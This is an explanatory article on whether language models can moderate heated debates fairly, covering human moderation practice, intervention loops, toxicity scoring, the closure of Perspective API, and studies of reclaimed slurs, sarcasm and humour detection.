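# Language models as debate moderators: whether an AI can handle heated exchanges fairly

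## What a debate moderator does and how a language model can do it

An AI debate moderator is a language model (a program that takes in and produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) that follows a discussion between people and can step in. It may call on the next speaker, sum up the discussion, warn someone about an insult or, on some platforms, remove a remark. Any such action that the participants notice is an intervention. Companies already sell software for the clerical work. The harder part is keeping an argument going between people who are angry with one another. Whether a model can do that fairly depends first on what the job involves. Most published tests used models older or smaller than the best ones of December 2026, so each result applies only to the model tested, as it was at the time.

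### The human job

The rules for moderators are strictest in formal debates and election forums. The League of Women Voters of Michigan's *Tips for Moderators* (2024) lets a moderator interrupt a candidate only for running over time or making a personal attack. The moderator also varies the speaking order so that everyone gets an equal chance to answer first and last, gives nobody extra time, and keeps a straight face whatever anyone says, because audiences are quick to spot partisanship.

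The League of Women Voters of Minnesota's *Candidate Forums* has scripts for handling disruptions and complaints. If the audience is rowdy, the moderator reminds them of the rules that the candidates agreed to, then warns that disruptive people will have to leave or the forum will stop. The moderator can also call a time-out or adjourn. If someone complains that one candidate keeps getting the better slot, the moderator explains how the organisers drew up the order. Fairness in this setting is mostly procedural, and anyone can check it, for example by timing the candidates' answers.

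People come to a citizens' meeting to work through a shared problem, not to win, and the moderator mainly asks questions. The National Issues Forums Institute's *Introduction to Moderating for Deliberation* (2025), a training workshop from a US nonprofit, covers four basic moves: a follow-up question, a question that invites a reaction to the last comment, a question that moves the group on, and a synthesis of the key points when the group needs one. If one person dominates, the moderator asks what others think. If a participant is difficult, the moderator becomes gradually firmer, which can include using body language, more assertive wording and a reminder of the guidelines. When emotions run high, the moderator acknowledges them without trying to suppress them and may call a short break.

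*The Skillful Moderator*, a guide from NAAEE, an association for environmental education, allows heated discussion in meetings as long as people attack ideas and not each other. Moderators encourage participants to say what they really think, even when it is unpopular, and draw out quiet members. They do not tolerate put-downs, name-calling or labels.

The League of Women Voters' *Questions That Can Support Civil Discourse* warns that every intervention takes some power and control away from the participants, so each one should matter. This warning matters more for a language model, which could comment after every remark without tiring.

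A comment thread has no time limit or speaking order, and often no end. People reply to the original post or to each other, sometimes hours apart. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) describes how volunteers and ordinary users do most of the moderating on sites such as Reddit. Professional moderators are rarer. *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!* (Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues, 2025) draws on one site that had them, Regulation Room, where members of the US public discuss proposed federal rules. Moderators there replied to about a quarter of some 3,000 comments. As well as policing bad behaviour, they helped people improve their comments and brought other users into the discussion.

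When online moderators have to discipline someone, they tend to start with gentle steps, then move to threats, and then to punishment. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "escalation ladder."

### Content moderation, facilitation and mediation

An invented exchange helps distinguish a moderator's tasks. At a public meeting on closing a street to cars, Ben calls Ana's plan "idiotic". Ana replies, "brilliant analysis, as always". Ben jokes that she will chain herself to a bollard. Ana says, "people like you never care". Meanwhile, Cem tries twice to speak, and the others ignore him.

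Content moderation means flagging, hiding or removing remarks that break a rule. A content moderator would check each of the four remarks separately. Under a rule that protects persons but not ideas, Ben's "idiotic" may pass because it describes a plan, while Ana's milder words about "people like you" may break the rule because they label Ben. The moderator would not consider Cem, because he never got to make a remark that could be flagged.

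Facilitation means taking part in a discussion in order to improve it. A facilitator may see Cem as the most urgent concern, and would naturally stop the back-and-forth to ask him what he wanted to say. Mediation is facilitation aimed at a conflict between particular people, in this case Ana and Ben. A mediator would try to find out the reasons for the sarcasm. Perhaps Ben needs the street for deliveries, or Ana has seen three earlier plans fail. *From Moderation to Mediation (2025)*, a study of "flame wars" on Reddit, contrasts mediation with removal and punishment, which can silence hostile speech without addressing its cause, so the hostility comes back.

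Korre and colleagues note that computer scientists mostly use "moderation" to mean flagging and removal, while social scientists prefer "facilitation" for the broader job, and some authors use the words interchangeably. The habit of thinking in terms of removal is also hard to break. Tsirmpas and colleagues asked experts in computational social science to mark where a discussion needed a facilitator, but in pilot rounds the experts kept looking for bad comments instead. The researchers had to give them a training task on the difference before the main survey.

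Governments' uses of AI follow the same division. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* covers 50 uses in 22 countries. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), which reports on the same joint study, lists facilitation and moderation as two separate types among nine. So far, governments more often use AI to analyse what citizens have sent in, answer their questions or translate than to facilitate or moderate.

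### From sorting questions to joining the discussion

Intelligence Squared U.S., a nonprofit known for staging formal public debates, has also used AI to analyse submissions. In October 2020 it used IBM's Watson system in a televised debate on whether to redistribute wealth. Members of the public had sent in more than 3,500 submissions online. IBM (2020) reported that its software extracted 1,600 usable arguments and 20 key points from them. Fortune (2020) reported that IBM also intended the tool for business customers.

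A human, John Donvan, moderated the debate. Watson's only role that night was to open the question-and-answer session after the main part of the debate, speaking in a synthetic voice. Donvan saw the benefit as hearing from more people. He said in Gizmodo's *Can AI Fix Our Broken Debates?* (2020) that with a live audience he could call on eight or nine people at most and had no idea whether their questions would be relevant.

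Even this modest role carried some influence, since a summary of public opinion shapes what the debaters then talk about. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side against redistribution won because its share rose by 17 percentage points, from 20 to 37, while the other side's rose by two. Small shifts in opinion can decide a contest scored this way, so a moderator who favoured one side could affect the result.

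Dakshi Agrawal, IBM's chief AI architect, said software of this kind could miss what any listener would grasp, such as that someone who "left my tea on the stove" has left a pot there. He thought real-time use might be possible in a decade. Well before then, language models that can hold a conversation made it possible to build systems that follow a live discussion message by message. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the first known study of such models as conversational moderators, which talk to offending users. Earlier systems had mostly deleted comments or banned people.

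### The moderator's loop

A language model runs only when it receives a request, so a program has to call it repeatedly for it to moderate a debate. In each round, the program collects the transcript and the rules and sends them to the model. The model judges the latest turns, decides whether to act, and writes a message if so. The next round begins after the participants have had a chance to respond.

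Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a version in which every step is easy to follow. Groups of three discussed in a text chat which of three job candidates to choose. Every 10 seconds the program looked for new messages. When it found one, it asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to score three possible interventions from 0 to 100:

- a summary, which scored higher when the group was discussing several things at once or when someone asked what it had already covered;
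- a nudge to a quiet member, which scored higher when that person had said nothing, or nothing of substance for several messages;
- a devil's-advocate message, which scored higher when people agreed quickly without looking at alternatives.

If the highest score was 70 or lower, the program did nothing. If it was above 70, the program sent GPT-5 a second request to write the highest-scoring intervention. Before posting it, the program checked for new messages. If there were any, it discarded the draft and started again with the updated transcript. The researchers had tested the system on pilot conversations to make sure it didn't interrupt productive exchanges or overlook a silent participant.

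The list of possible interventions limits such a moderator as much as its judgement does. At the street meeting, this system might well have nudged Cem, but it had no intervention for an insult, however high the model might have scored the insult.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a freer design that uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The program consults the model after every message, while people are still typing, and likewise discards any draft if a new message arrives before it is posted. Each time, the model returns a reason for its timing, a decision to speak or stay silent, any message, and the rules it relied on. The program logs all of this even when the model stays silent, which matters for fairness because a moderator can favour one side by what it lets pass as well as by what it says to the other.

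Neither design has a separate step for watching the response. Replies join the transcript, which the model reads on the next round. If Ana answers a warning with another jibe, the model reads it as the newest turn. The loop also doesn't define a good decision, and researchers use at least three definitions of when an intervention is needed.

Some parts of the job require little judgement. The facilitator in *Ethics Training Agents (2026)*, a system for group discussions of ethical problems, queues speakers, names who answers next and moves the group to its closing phase once a stage has lasted more than nine minutes. Keeping a running summary was harder, because when the model summarised the whole discussion afresh each time, the summary changed so drastically that participants had trouble following the discussion. Microsoft sells a Facilitator for Teams meetings that tracks the agenda, runs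 a countdown timer, takes notes and alerts people when the meeting overruns, but none of its listed features deals with how participants treat one another.

### What reaches the model

The model works from a prompt, the text that the program sends it with each request. A prompt for moderation usually holds standing instructions (often in a separate part, the system prompt), the rules of the discussion and some or all of the transcript. Jundi and colleagues wrote theirs by turning professional moderators' guidelines into instructions. Liu and colleagues left the model unchanged and put its whole strategy into a "playbook" of rules in ordinary English. Changing the prompt changes how the same model moderates, so whoever writes it holds much of the power that a chairperson would.

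Designers also withhold some information from the model, which guards against some kinds of unfairness. In Liu and colleagues' system, the model receives the task description, a list of participants under aliases, and the live transcript, but not the participants' demographic details or survey answers. Córdova and colleagues kept the candidates' qualifications from GPT-5 so that it could not use them to push a group towards the right answer.

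Other gaps come from working with text rather than from anyone's choice. A written transcript doesn't record tone of voice, laughter or glances across the room, so the model can't know whether Ana grinned at the joke about the bollard. In a chat, Cem's attempts to speak might appear as two messages without a reply, but in a hall they might be a raised hand and an intake of breath, which a transcript wouldn't record. A text-only moderator also can't use the body language that the National Issues Forums Institute recommends for handling a difficult participant. An operator could feed a model sound or video, but the experimental systems described above run on text.

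The model also lacks the participants' history unless someone supplies it. Ana and Ben may be old friends who always talk like this, or neighbours who have been feuding for years. Tsirmpas and colleagues showed both people and models only six comments from each discussion, because human facilitators in slow online threads also tend to act on the last few comments. The model may not have the group's norms either. Korre and colleagues point out that most online discussions take place in communities with their own customs and hierarchies. A human facilitator has standing in the group that comes from belonging to it. A word that passes as banter in one residents' association may end a friendship in another. An operator can include some of this in a prompt, but only what somebody has thought to put into words.

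### Counting mistakes

Three measures describe how often a moderator makes mistakes. Suppose a meeting has 200 remarks, 20 of which are personal attacks. The AI moderator flags 15 of the attacks and 15 harmless remarks.

Recall is the share of real problems that the system catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 15 of 30, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable remarks that it wrongly flags, here 15 of 180, or about 8%.

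The last two figures describe the same 15 mistakes, but a false positive rate of 8% sounds tolerable even though half of the warnings went to people who had done nothing wrong. The gap is wider in a calmer forum. If only 20 of 2,000 remarks are attacks, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the moderator still catches 15 attacks but also flags 165 harmless remarks, so precision drops to about 8%. A system that does reasonably well on a test set full of insults can therefore give mostly mistaken warnings in an ordinary discussion, where insults are rare.

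Raising the score a moderator needs before acting, such as the 70 in Córdova and colleagues' system, generally reduces false alarms but increases missed problems. All three measures also depend on someone having decided which 20 remarks were attacks. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Ana's "people like you never care" is an attack, and reclassifying even a few such remarks changes every figure.

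## Judging whether a remark is toxic

An AI moderator needs a way to decide whether a remark went too far before it can warn anyone. Most tools for this measure toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. The two main kinds are classifiers and language models. A classifier scores each remark, and the operator picks the threshold that triggers a response. A language model judges the remark against a written policy.

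### Scores and thresholds

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments and ask people to label them. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free Google service. Three to ten paid raters judged each comment for it, according to documentation copied by the software vendor ModsysML. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, its label was 0.6. The developers then train a model to predict the labels from the text, and the model gives each new comment a number between 0 and 1.

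The operator decides what to do with that score. Coral, a comment system for news sites, has a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose comment scores above that can revise it, and if the new version still scores too high, Coral holds it for a human moderator.

Suppose a classifier gives 0.75 to Ben's remark that Ana's plan is "idiotic" and 0.45 to Ana's "people like you never care". These scores are invented, but plausible for a model trained on many toxic comments containing "idiotic". Under the rule that protects people but not ideas, only Ana's remark is an attack. At a threshold of 0.8, the software flags neither remark. At 0.7, it flags only Ben's. At 0.4, it flags both, along with any other remark that scores between 0.4 and 0.7. No threshold flags Ana's remark without Ben's, because the classifier gave hers the lower score.

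On real data, classifiers rank remarks fairly well, but not well enough to be used without human review. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 for hate speech, which targets protected groups and is narrower than toxicity. Only 0.29% were hateful. The 3.2% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest included about half of the hateful ones, so the scores are useful for deciding what a human should review first. By those figures, though, only about one in 22 of the top-scored tweets would be hateful.

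No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which gave a verdict instead of a score, caught much of the hate speech but with very low precision. The classifiers' false alarms came mainly from tweets that were profane or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. Ben's "idiotic" poses the same problem because it resembles an attack but the rule allows it.

### Insulting a plan and insulting a person

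Ana can answer "idiotic" by defending her plan, but Ben can't answer "people like you never care" the same way, because it dismisses his view based on who he is. Others who agree with him may feel that the remark applies to them too.

Perspective's main toxicity score covers rudeness towards both people and plans, but the service also has narrower scores. The software documentation *perspective package* defines an insult as a negative comment "towards a person or a group of people", and Google lists a separate score for attacks on a fellow commenter. An operator who wants to protect only people could use these instead. The narrower scores would still have to detect a remark like Ana's, which contains no insulting word.

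*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) describes two degrees of such implicit toxicity. In the first, people plainly say something harmful without using toxic words, as Ana does here. In the second, they say one thing and imply another, as in her "brilliant analysis, as always". Annotators read Reddit threads in six languages and recorded what each comment implied, about whom, and what part that person had in the conversation. In those terms, Ben attributes a bad quality to a plan, while Ana attributes bad behaviour to a group that includes another participant. Language models did better than chance at producing such descriptions, but had a lot of room for improvement.

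*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on a similar task, identifying whether toxic posts about AI targeted people who favour AI, people who oppose it or the AI systems themselves. The models agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 for GPT-5-mini and 0.41 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

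kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each flag half of 100 remarks at random, they will agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 65, kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.30. Kappa is 1 when the judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

### Ruling from a written policy

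An operator who uses a language model to judge remarks writes a rule instead of relying on a general toxicity score. The operator puts the rule and the remark in the prompt, and the model returns a verdict, often with a category or a reason.

For the street meeting, the policy might be "Criticise ideas as harshly as you like, but do not insult or label other participants." A model that follows it should pass "idiotic" and flag "people like you never care". If the organisers decide to ban all insulting language, they can change the sentence to make "idiotic" a violation, without relabelling thousands of comments. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives the example of an administrator who adds a ban on mentioning cryptocurrencies to the prompt of Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, without retraining it. However, small changes in wording can also shift rulings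 in ways the writer didn't intend.

### The end of Perspective API

Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes training on hundreds of thousands of labelled comments and an early test at the New York Times. The newspaper's moderators were reading about 11,000 comments a day, and it could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Adams (2018), in the Google blog post *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations*, reports that the newspaper tripled the number of articles open to comments with Perspective's help.

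Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective API was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) described a single model for many languages, trained on 38 million labelled records. The model processed text as bytes instead of using a fixed vocabulary, which helped with misspellings and disguised insults.

Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested using Perspective to help human moderators choose what to review, or to show commenters how their words might come across.

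Researchers also came to depend on the service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it and concluded that the service was never fit for such a central role. It scored each text without the conversation around it, so "people like you never care" would get the same score in a quarrel as in a comment quoting someone else's insult. Its scores also weren't calibrated, so a score of 0.8 didn't reliably mean that eight in ten people would find the remark toxic, even though the training labels recorded the share of raters who found each comment toxic.

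Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users access to a fixed version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that rescoring the output of well-known language models with a newer version of Jigsaw's model changed their ranking. Hartmann and colleagues note that the number of prompts counted as toxic in one standard test set fell by 49%. A website that kept its threshold at 0.8 through a change like that could have enforced a different standard without anyone deciding to.

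The service will close after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for forum software, one reply already recommends a language-model tool that operators can adapt to each community.

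Four of the systems that might replace it differ in what they return and in how much control the operator has:

| System | Developer | What it returns | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-moderation | OpenAI | A score for each category, such as hate or harassment | OpenAI sets the categories; the operator chooses thresholds |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Safe or unsafe, with a hazard category | 14 standard categories, or a policy that the operator puts in the prompt |
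| ShieldGemma | Google | The probability that a text breaks a written policy | The operator can edit the policy and choose the threshold |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Yes or no on whether a request is harmful, a reply is harmful, or a reply is a refusal | The developer, through training |

ShieldGemma combines the two methods. The program gives the model a policy and asks whether the text violates it, then calculates a score from the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". The operator still has to choose a threshold.

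Silent changes remain a problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name ending in "latest", so the model may change while the name stays the same, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. Llama Guard and WildGuard are also mainly meant to screen conversations with chatbots, which differ from an argument between two people.

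### The audit of reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is a word once used to demean a group but now used by some of the group's members among themselves, in pride or friendship. Such words are hard for a moderator to judge because the same word can be an attack or a greeting. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested the four systems in the table and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B) on reclaimed slurs, with Perspective API included for comparison.

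The test used 300 English-language posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post, and their majority vote served as the right answer. Some systems can't answer "reclaimed" or "derogatory", so a flag from them counted as "derogatory".

The models' agreement with the community's majority ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only with definitions added to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though it was designed to judge requests to a chatbot. Agreement was generally highest for the slur against women and lowest for the one against Black people.

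Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved F1, which combines precision and recall, at spotting reclaimed posts for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model, but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mostly because it became more lenient. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Raising the threshold for flagging a post would have had a similar effect, including a greater risk of missing real attacks.

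The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. With definitions in the prompt, the models repeated the definitions' wording whether or not they judged a remark toxic, and mentioned fewer specifics of the remark, such as a playful tone. A moderator's explanation can therefore sound faithful to the policy without showing that the model understood the remark any better.

The annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the group in question, but the basic prompt didn't include that assumption. The expanded prompt introduced it together with the definitions. Some of the original disagreement may therefore come from the models answering a different question, and the definitions may account for only part of the improvement. Chance and Chang also conclude that a prompt can't steer Llama Guard, but they appear to have run it only with its standard categories.

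The models the audit tested are old or small by the standards of December 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the others have between seven and nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The audit is good evidence about ready-made tools that a platform might adopt when Perspective closes, but much weaker evidence about the best current models, which it didn't test.

The annotators whose majority votes served as the right answers also disagreed with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the annotations, measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two judges. On whether a use was reclaimed, alpha was 0.05 for the slur against Black people, 0.07 for the one against LGBTQIA+ people and 0.18 for the one against women. Many of the majority votes must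 have been narrow, so even a thoughtful member of the community would often have failed to match them. The low kappas partly reflect how ambiguous the posts were.

### Cases that are hard for people and models

An AI moderator would be safer if it could tell which remarks are hard to judge and pass them to a human. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) tested one possible signal of difficulty, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. The study used reasoning models, which write out their intermediate steps, so the length of the reasoning can be counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

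In the experiment, 1,854 US adults each saw 15 pairs of artificial social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six models then judged the same pairs. Three were leading models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The others were smaller open models: Kimi-VL, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 26B, the newest of which came out in April 2026.

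When both posts in a pair contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 31% longer to choose than on other pairs, and the models used 51% to 306% more tokens. Neither people nor models could just pick the post with the worse word, so they had more to consider. In a sample of Gemini's reasoning summaries, the model mentioned the topic, the replies and the number of likes more often for these pairs.

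People took about 69% longer to judge pairs with no slur in either post than pairs in which only one post had a racist slur, and the models used roughly two to eleven times as many tokens. Remarks in a civic debate are more likely to resemble the slur-free posts, so an AI moderator there may face a larger share of difficult cases than one that mainly screens for slurs.

Token counts were a better guide to which kinds of cases were difficult than to which individual decisions were. Token use correlated with human response time at only 0.15 to 0.19 for single pairs, but at 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs. Models still agreed with humans less often on pairs where they reasoned longer. A model chose the same post as the human 75% to 95% of the time on the fifth of pairs where it reasoned least, but only 51% to 63% of the time on the fifth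 where it reasoned most, compared with 50% for guessing.

An operator could therefore have a person review remarks that prompt unusually long reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work in a live debate, where a moderator judges remarks one at a time rather than in pairs. It also doesn't show that the human choices were better than the models', because only one person judged each pair and other people might have disagreed with that person as often as the models did.

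### What counts as correct

Measuring accuracy in judging toxicity requires a correct label for each remark, usually decided by a majority vote among annotators. This works well if annotators disagree because of carelessness, since enough votes will cancel out the mistakes. But *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, treats disagreement about toxicity as meaningful. When Schouten and colleagues examined apparent conflicts in their own annotations, they found that many reflected defensible readings of the same comment.

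Judges sometimes disagree because they lack context. In the study by Chance and colleagues, one annotator took a post about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. More information about the author or the conversation might have settled that, but it wouldn't settle every disagreement, because people also differ in what they will tolerate. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that 17,280 people who rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan differed in what they wanted to see online. Recruiting judges from the affected community doesn't remove the problem either, as the low agreement over reclaimed slurs shows.

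Perspective's definition predicts that a toxic remark will drive people away, but the effect depends on the reader, so checking whether people leave does not settle whether a remark is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. A hostile remark can keep some people in an argument while others leave, and counting only those who stay would miss those who left.

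A clear rule settles some cases. Under the street meeting's rule, "idiotic" is acceptable however many people dislike it, and a moderator that flags it is wrong. But the rule doesn't settle whether "people like you" is a label for Ben or a clumsy complaint about the council. A fair test of such remarks would record how the human judges split and compare the model with a typical individual judge as well as with the majority.

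The split could also guide what the moderator does. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that scores reflect how much people agree, not how confident the model is. If nine people in ten would call Ana's remark an attack, a warning is easy to defend. If only five would, the moderator could ask her what she meant before deciding whether she broke a rule.

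## Telling a joke from an attack

Written policies work best on literal remarks, and jokes often aren't literal. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, a survey by Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), gives the example of "Yeah, right", which can be sincere agreement or a sarcastic dismissal. The same joke can also bring people together or belittle someone, depending largely on who tells it, to whom, and whether the target laughs. If Ana says she will chain herself to a bollard, she is laughing at herself, but Ben may be laughing at her if he says it. *Not All Jokes Land* (Shafiei and Saffari, 2025) notes that humour at work can strengthen a team when people use it well, and damage the joker's credibility when they don't.

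A moderator has to judge whether the speaker meant a remark as a joke, whether it is funny, whether it is offensive, and whether it raises or lowers the tension. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a crude joke about the council might offend half the room but still lower the tension by making both debaters laugh for the first time.

Researchers have rated humour and offence together since at least 2020, when they labelled memes for humour, sarcasm and offensiveness in a collection called Memotion (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026, *Harm or Humor*). HaHackathon, a contest at the SemEval 2021 workshop on language software, used English tweets labelled for humour, funniness and offensiveness. Its labels cover three of the four judgements but leave out the effect on the tension, which matters most to someone trying to keep a discussion going.

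### Ana's sarcasm and Ben's bollard

Ana's "brilliant analysis, as always" is literally praise, and only Ben's "idiotic" just before it makes clear that she means the opposite. People who like her plan may find it funny. Any offense comes mostly from "as always", which suggests that Ben generally talks nonsense, not just in this comment. That is a mild breach of the rule that protects people but not ideas, though many human moderators would let it go as a fair response to "idiotic". It probably raises the tension a little, since Ben's next remark is about Ana rather than her plan.

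Ben's line is plainly a joke in form, because nobody expects Ana to chain herself to anything, though listeners need to know that protesters sometimes do. It contains no rude words, but it portrays Ana as a fanatic. Ben may be teasing her fondly if she once chained herself to a tree and likes telling the story, but if the council has treated her as a crank for years, he is repeating that insult as a joke.

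One clue in the transcript is Ana's reply, "people like you never care", which suggests that she took the joke badly. A model that rules on Ben's line as soon as he sends it doesn't have her reply yet.

### Detecting sarcasm that isn't there

If a moderator misses Ana's sarcasm, it will be unable to make sense of Ben's reply. It could also start a quarrel by reading sarcasm into a sincere compliment, a mistake models made in several 2026 tests.

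The most lopsided result comes from *BanglaMemeX* (Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), in which three native speakers labelled 3,000 Bangla memes "not sarcastic", "little sarcastic" or "very sarcastic". A panel of models then judged the memes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each explained the meme, three open models criticised the explanations, and GPT-5.2 gave the final verdict. The panel called 59% of the non-sarcastic memes "very sarcastic" and another 35% "little sarcastic". Overall, it chose the right sarcasm label 32% of the time, while always answering "little sarcastic" would have been right about half the time.

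Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 68.5%, far better than the panel it belonged to. The researchers found that the critics sometimes turned a plausible reading into a harsher moral judgement, which GPT-5.2 then kept. But GPT-5.2 scored only 42% by itself, so letting it make the final decision may explain part of the failure. Human evaluators still rated the panel's explanations slightly above those of any single model. This suggests that adding a second model to check the first may not make rulings more accurate, and that a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong ruling. The result may not fully apply to debates, though, because much of a meme's meaning is in the picture.

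Tone of voice can help a model detect sarcasm, but it doesn't always reduce mistakes. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two models that process speech, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, on English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy. Adding the recording to the transcript generally raised F1 by a few points. But with Qwen3-Omni on the English clips, false alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips while missed sarcasm fell by 7.5%, so the model made more mistakes in total.

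In their false alarms, the models treated high pitch and irregular pauses as signs of sarcasm, although the sarcastic lines in the English clips were lower in pitch than the sincere ones. When the researchers altered only the pitch and pauses of sincere recordings, the models wrongly called up to 60% of them sarcastic. The alteration also misled Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In a public meeting, a model could mistake a nervous speaker's rising voice and frequent pauses for sarcasm, though the researchers didn't test real nervous speakers.

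Sound did help some other models. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, gave six open models 650 sitcom clips, half of them sarcastic. Removing the sound lowered three models' macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged across the categories) by 0.07 to 0.16. Some models did best with a transcript and others with video or their own written description of the clip, so operators would have to test the model they plan to use. Even then they would lack a firm standard, because the people who labelled these clips agreed only weakly in one round (a kappa of 0.23) and moderately in another (0.59).

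Some signs of sarcasm are specific to one community. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that in Nigerian public debate, switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm, and that tests built from English-only material miss this. A model that doesn't know the convention could take a sarcastic remark literally.

### Getting the joke, and finding it funny

A model can recognise that Ben is joking without understanding the joke. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) asked eight models to explain 600 jokes. Half were puns. The rest came from Reddit, and half of those depended on knowing about particular people or events. One researcher scored all 4,800 explanations for accuracy and completeness, and two other people checked a sample.

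The models did best on puns that use one word with two meanings and worst on topical jokes. GPT-4o was the strongest model overall, but no model reliably explained every kind of joke. One joke relied on a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry detergent pods. GPT-4o and the other large models in the example identified the reference, but their smaller versions missed it. GPT-4o mini's explanation was that teenagers are messy eaters.

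All eight models are now old, and newer ones may well know more about the world. But the jokes dated from 2008 to 2019 and referred to events in the models' training data. Even a better model would not understand a joke about something Ana did at last month's meeting unless the prompt mentioned it.

Judging whether a joke is funny is harder still, because people don't agree. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,947 recorded rounds of an online party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 chose the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

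The models' low scores are hard to interpret because each round records only one player's taste. Always choosing the most popular card would have matched the player only 19% of the time, so nobody knows how high a good score would be. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. Pairs of models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any model agreed with the players. Part of that agreement came from shared preferences for certain topics and card positions, so a second model may be a poor substitute for a second person's sense of humour.

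A moderator needs to notice whether the people in the discussion are amused by a joke, and the card game didn't test that. It doesn't need good taste in jokes, since human moderators often deal with jokes they don't find funny.

### Harmful jokes

Most of the evidence concerns offence. The largest of these tests, by Sharshar and colleagues, covers about 3,000 written jokes, 6,000 memes and 1,200 short videos in English and Arabic, including some videos that need no language. Seven annotators labelled every item as safe or harmful. They divided the harmful jokes into overt ones, such as those with slurs or graphic images, and covert ones, which a reader has to work out. GPT-5.2 had the best overall scores on written jokes:

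| Jokes judged by GPT-5.2 | Overt harm caught | Covert harm caught | Safe jokes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 90% | 88% | 8% |
| Arabic text | 86% | 72% | 12% |
| English memes | 89% | 50% | 14% |
| Arabic memes | 47% | 42% | 8% |

The last column is calculated from the study's accuracy figures and the number of jokes of each kind. It matters for a debate because a moderator that flags harmless banter looks humourless, and people may stop listening to it. Recall alone can be misleading. ALLaM, a smaller model built for Arabic, caught at least 92% of the harmful Arabic text jokes, but the same calculation implies that it also flagged about three-quarters of the safe ones.

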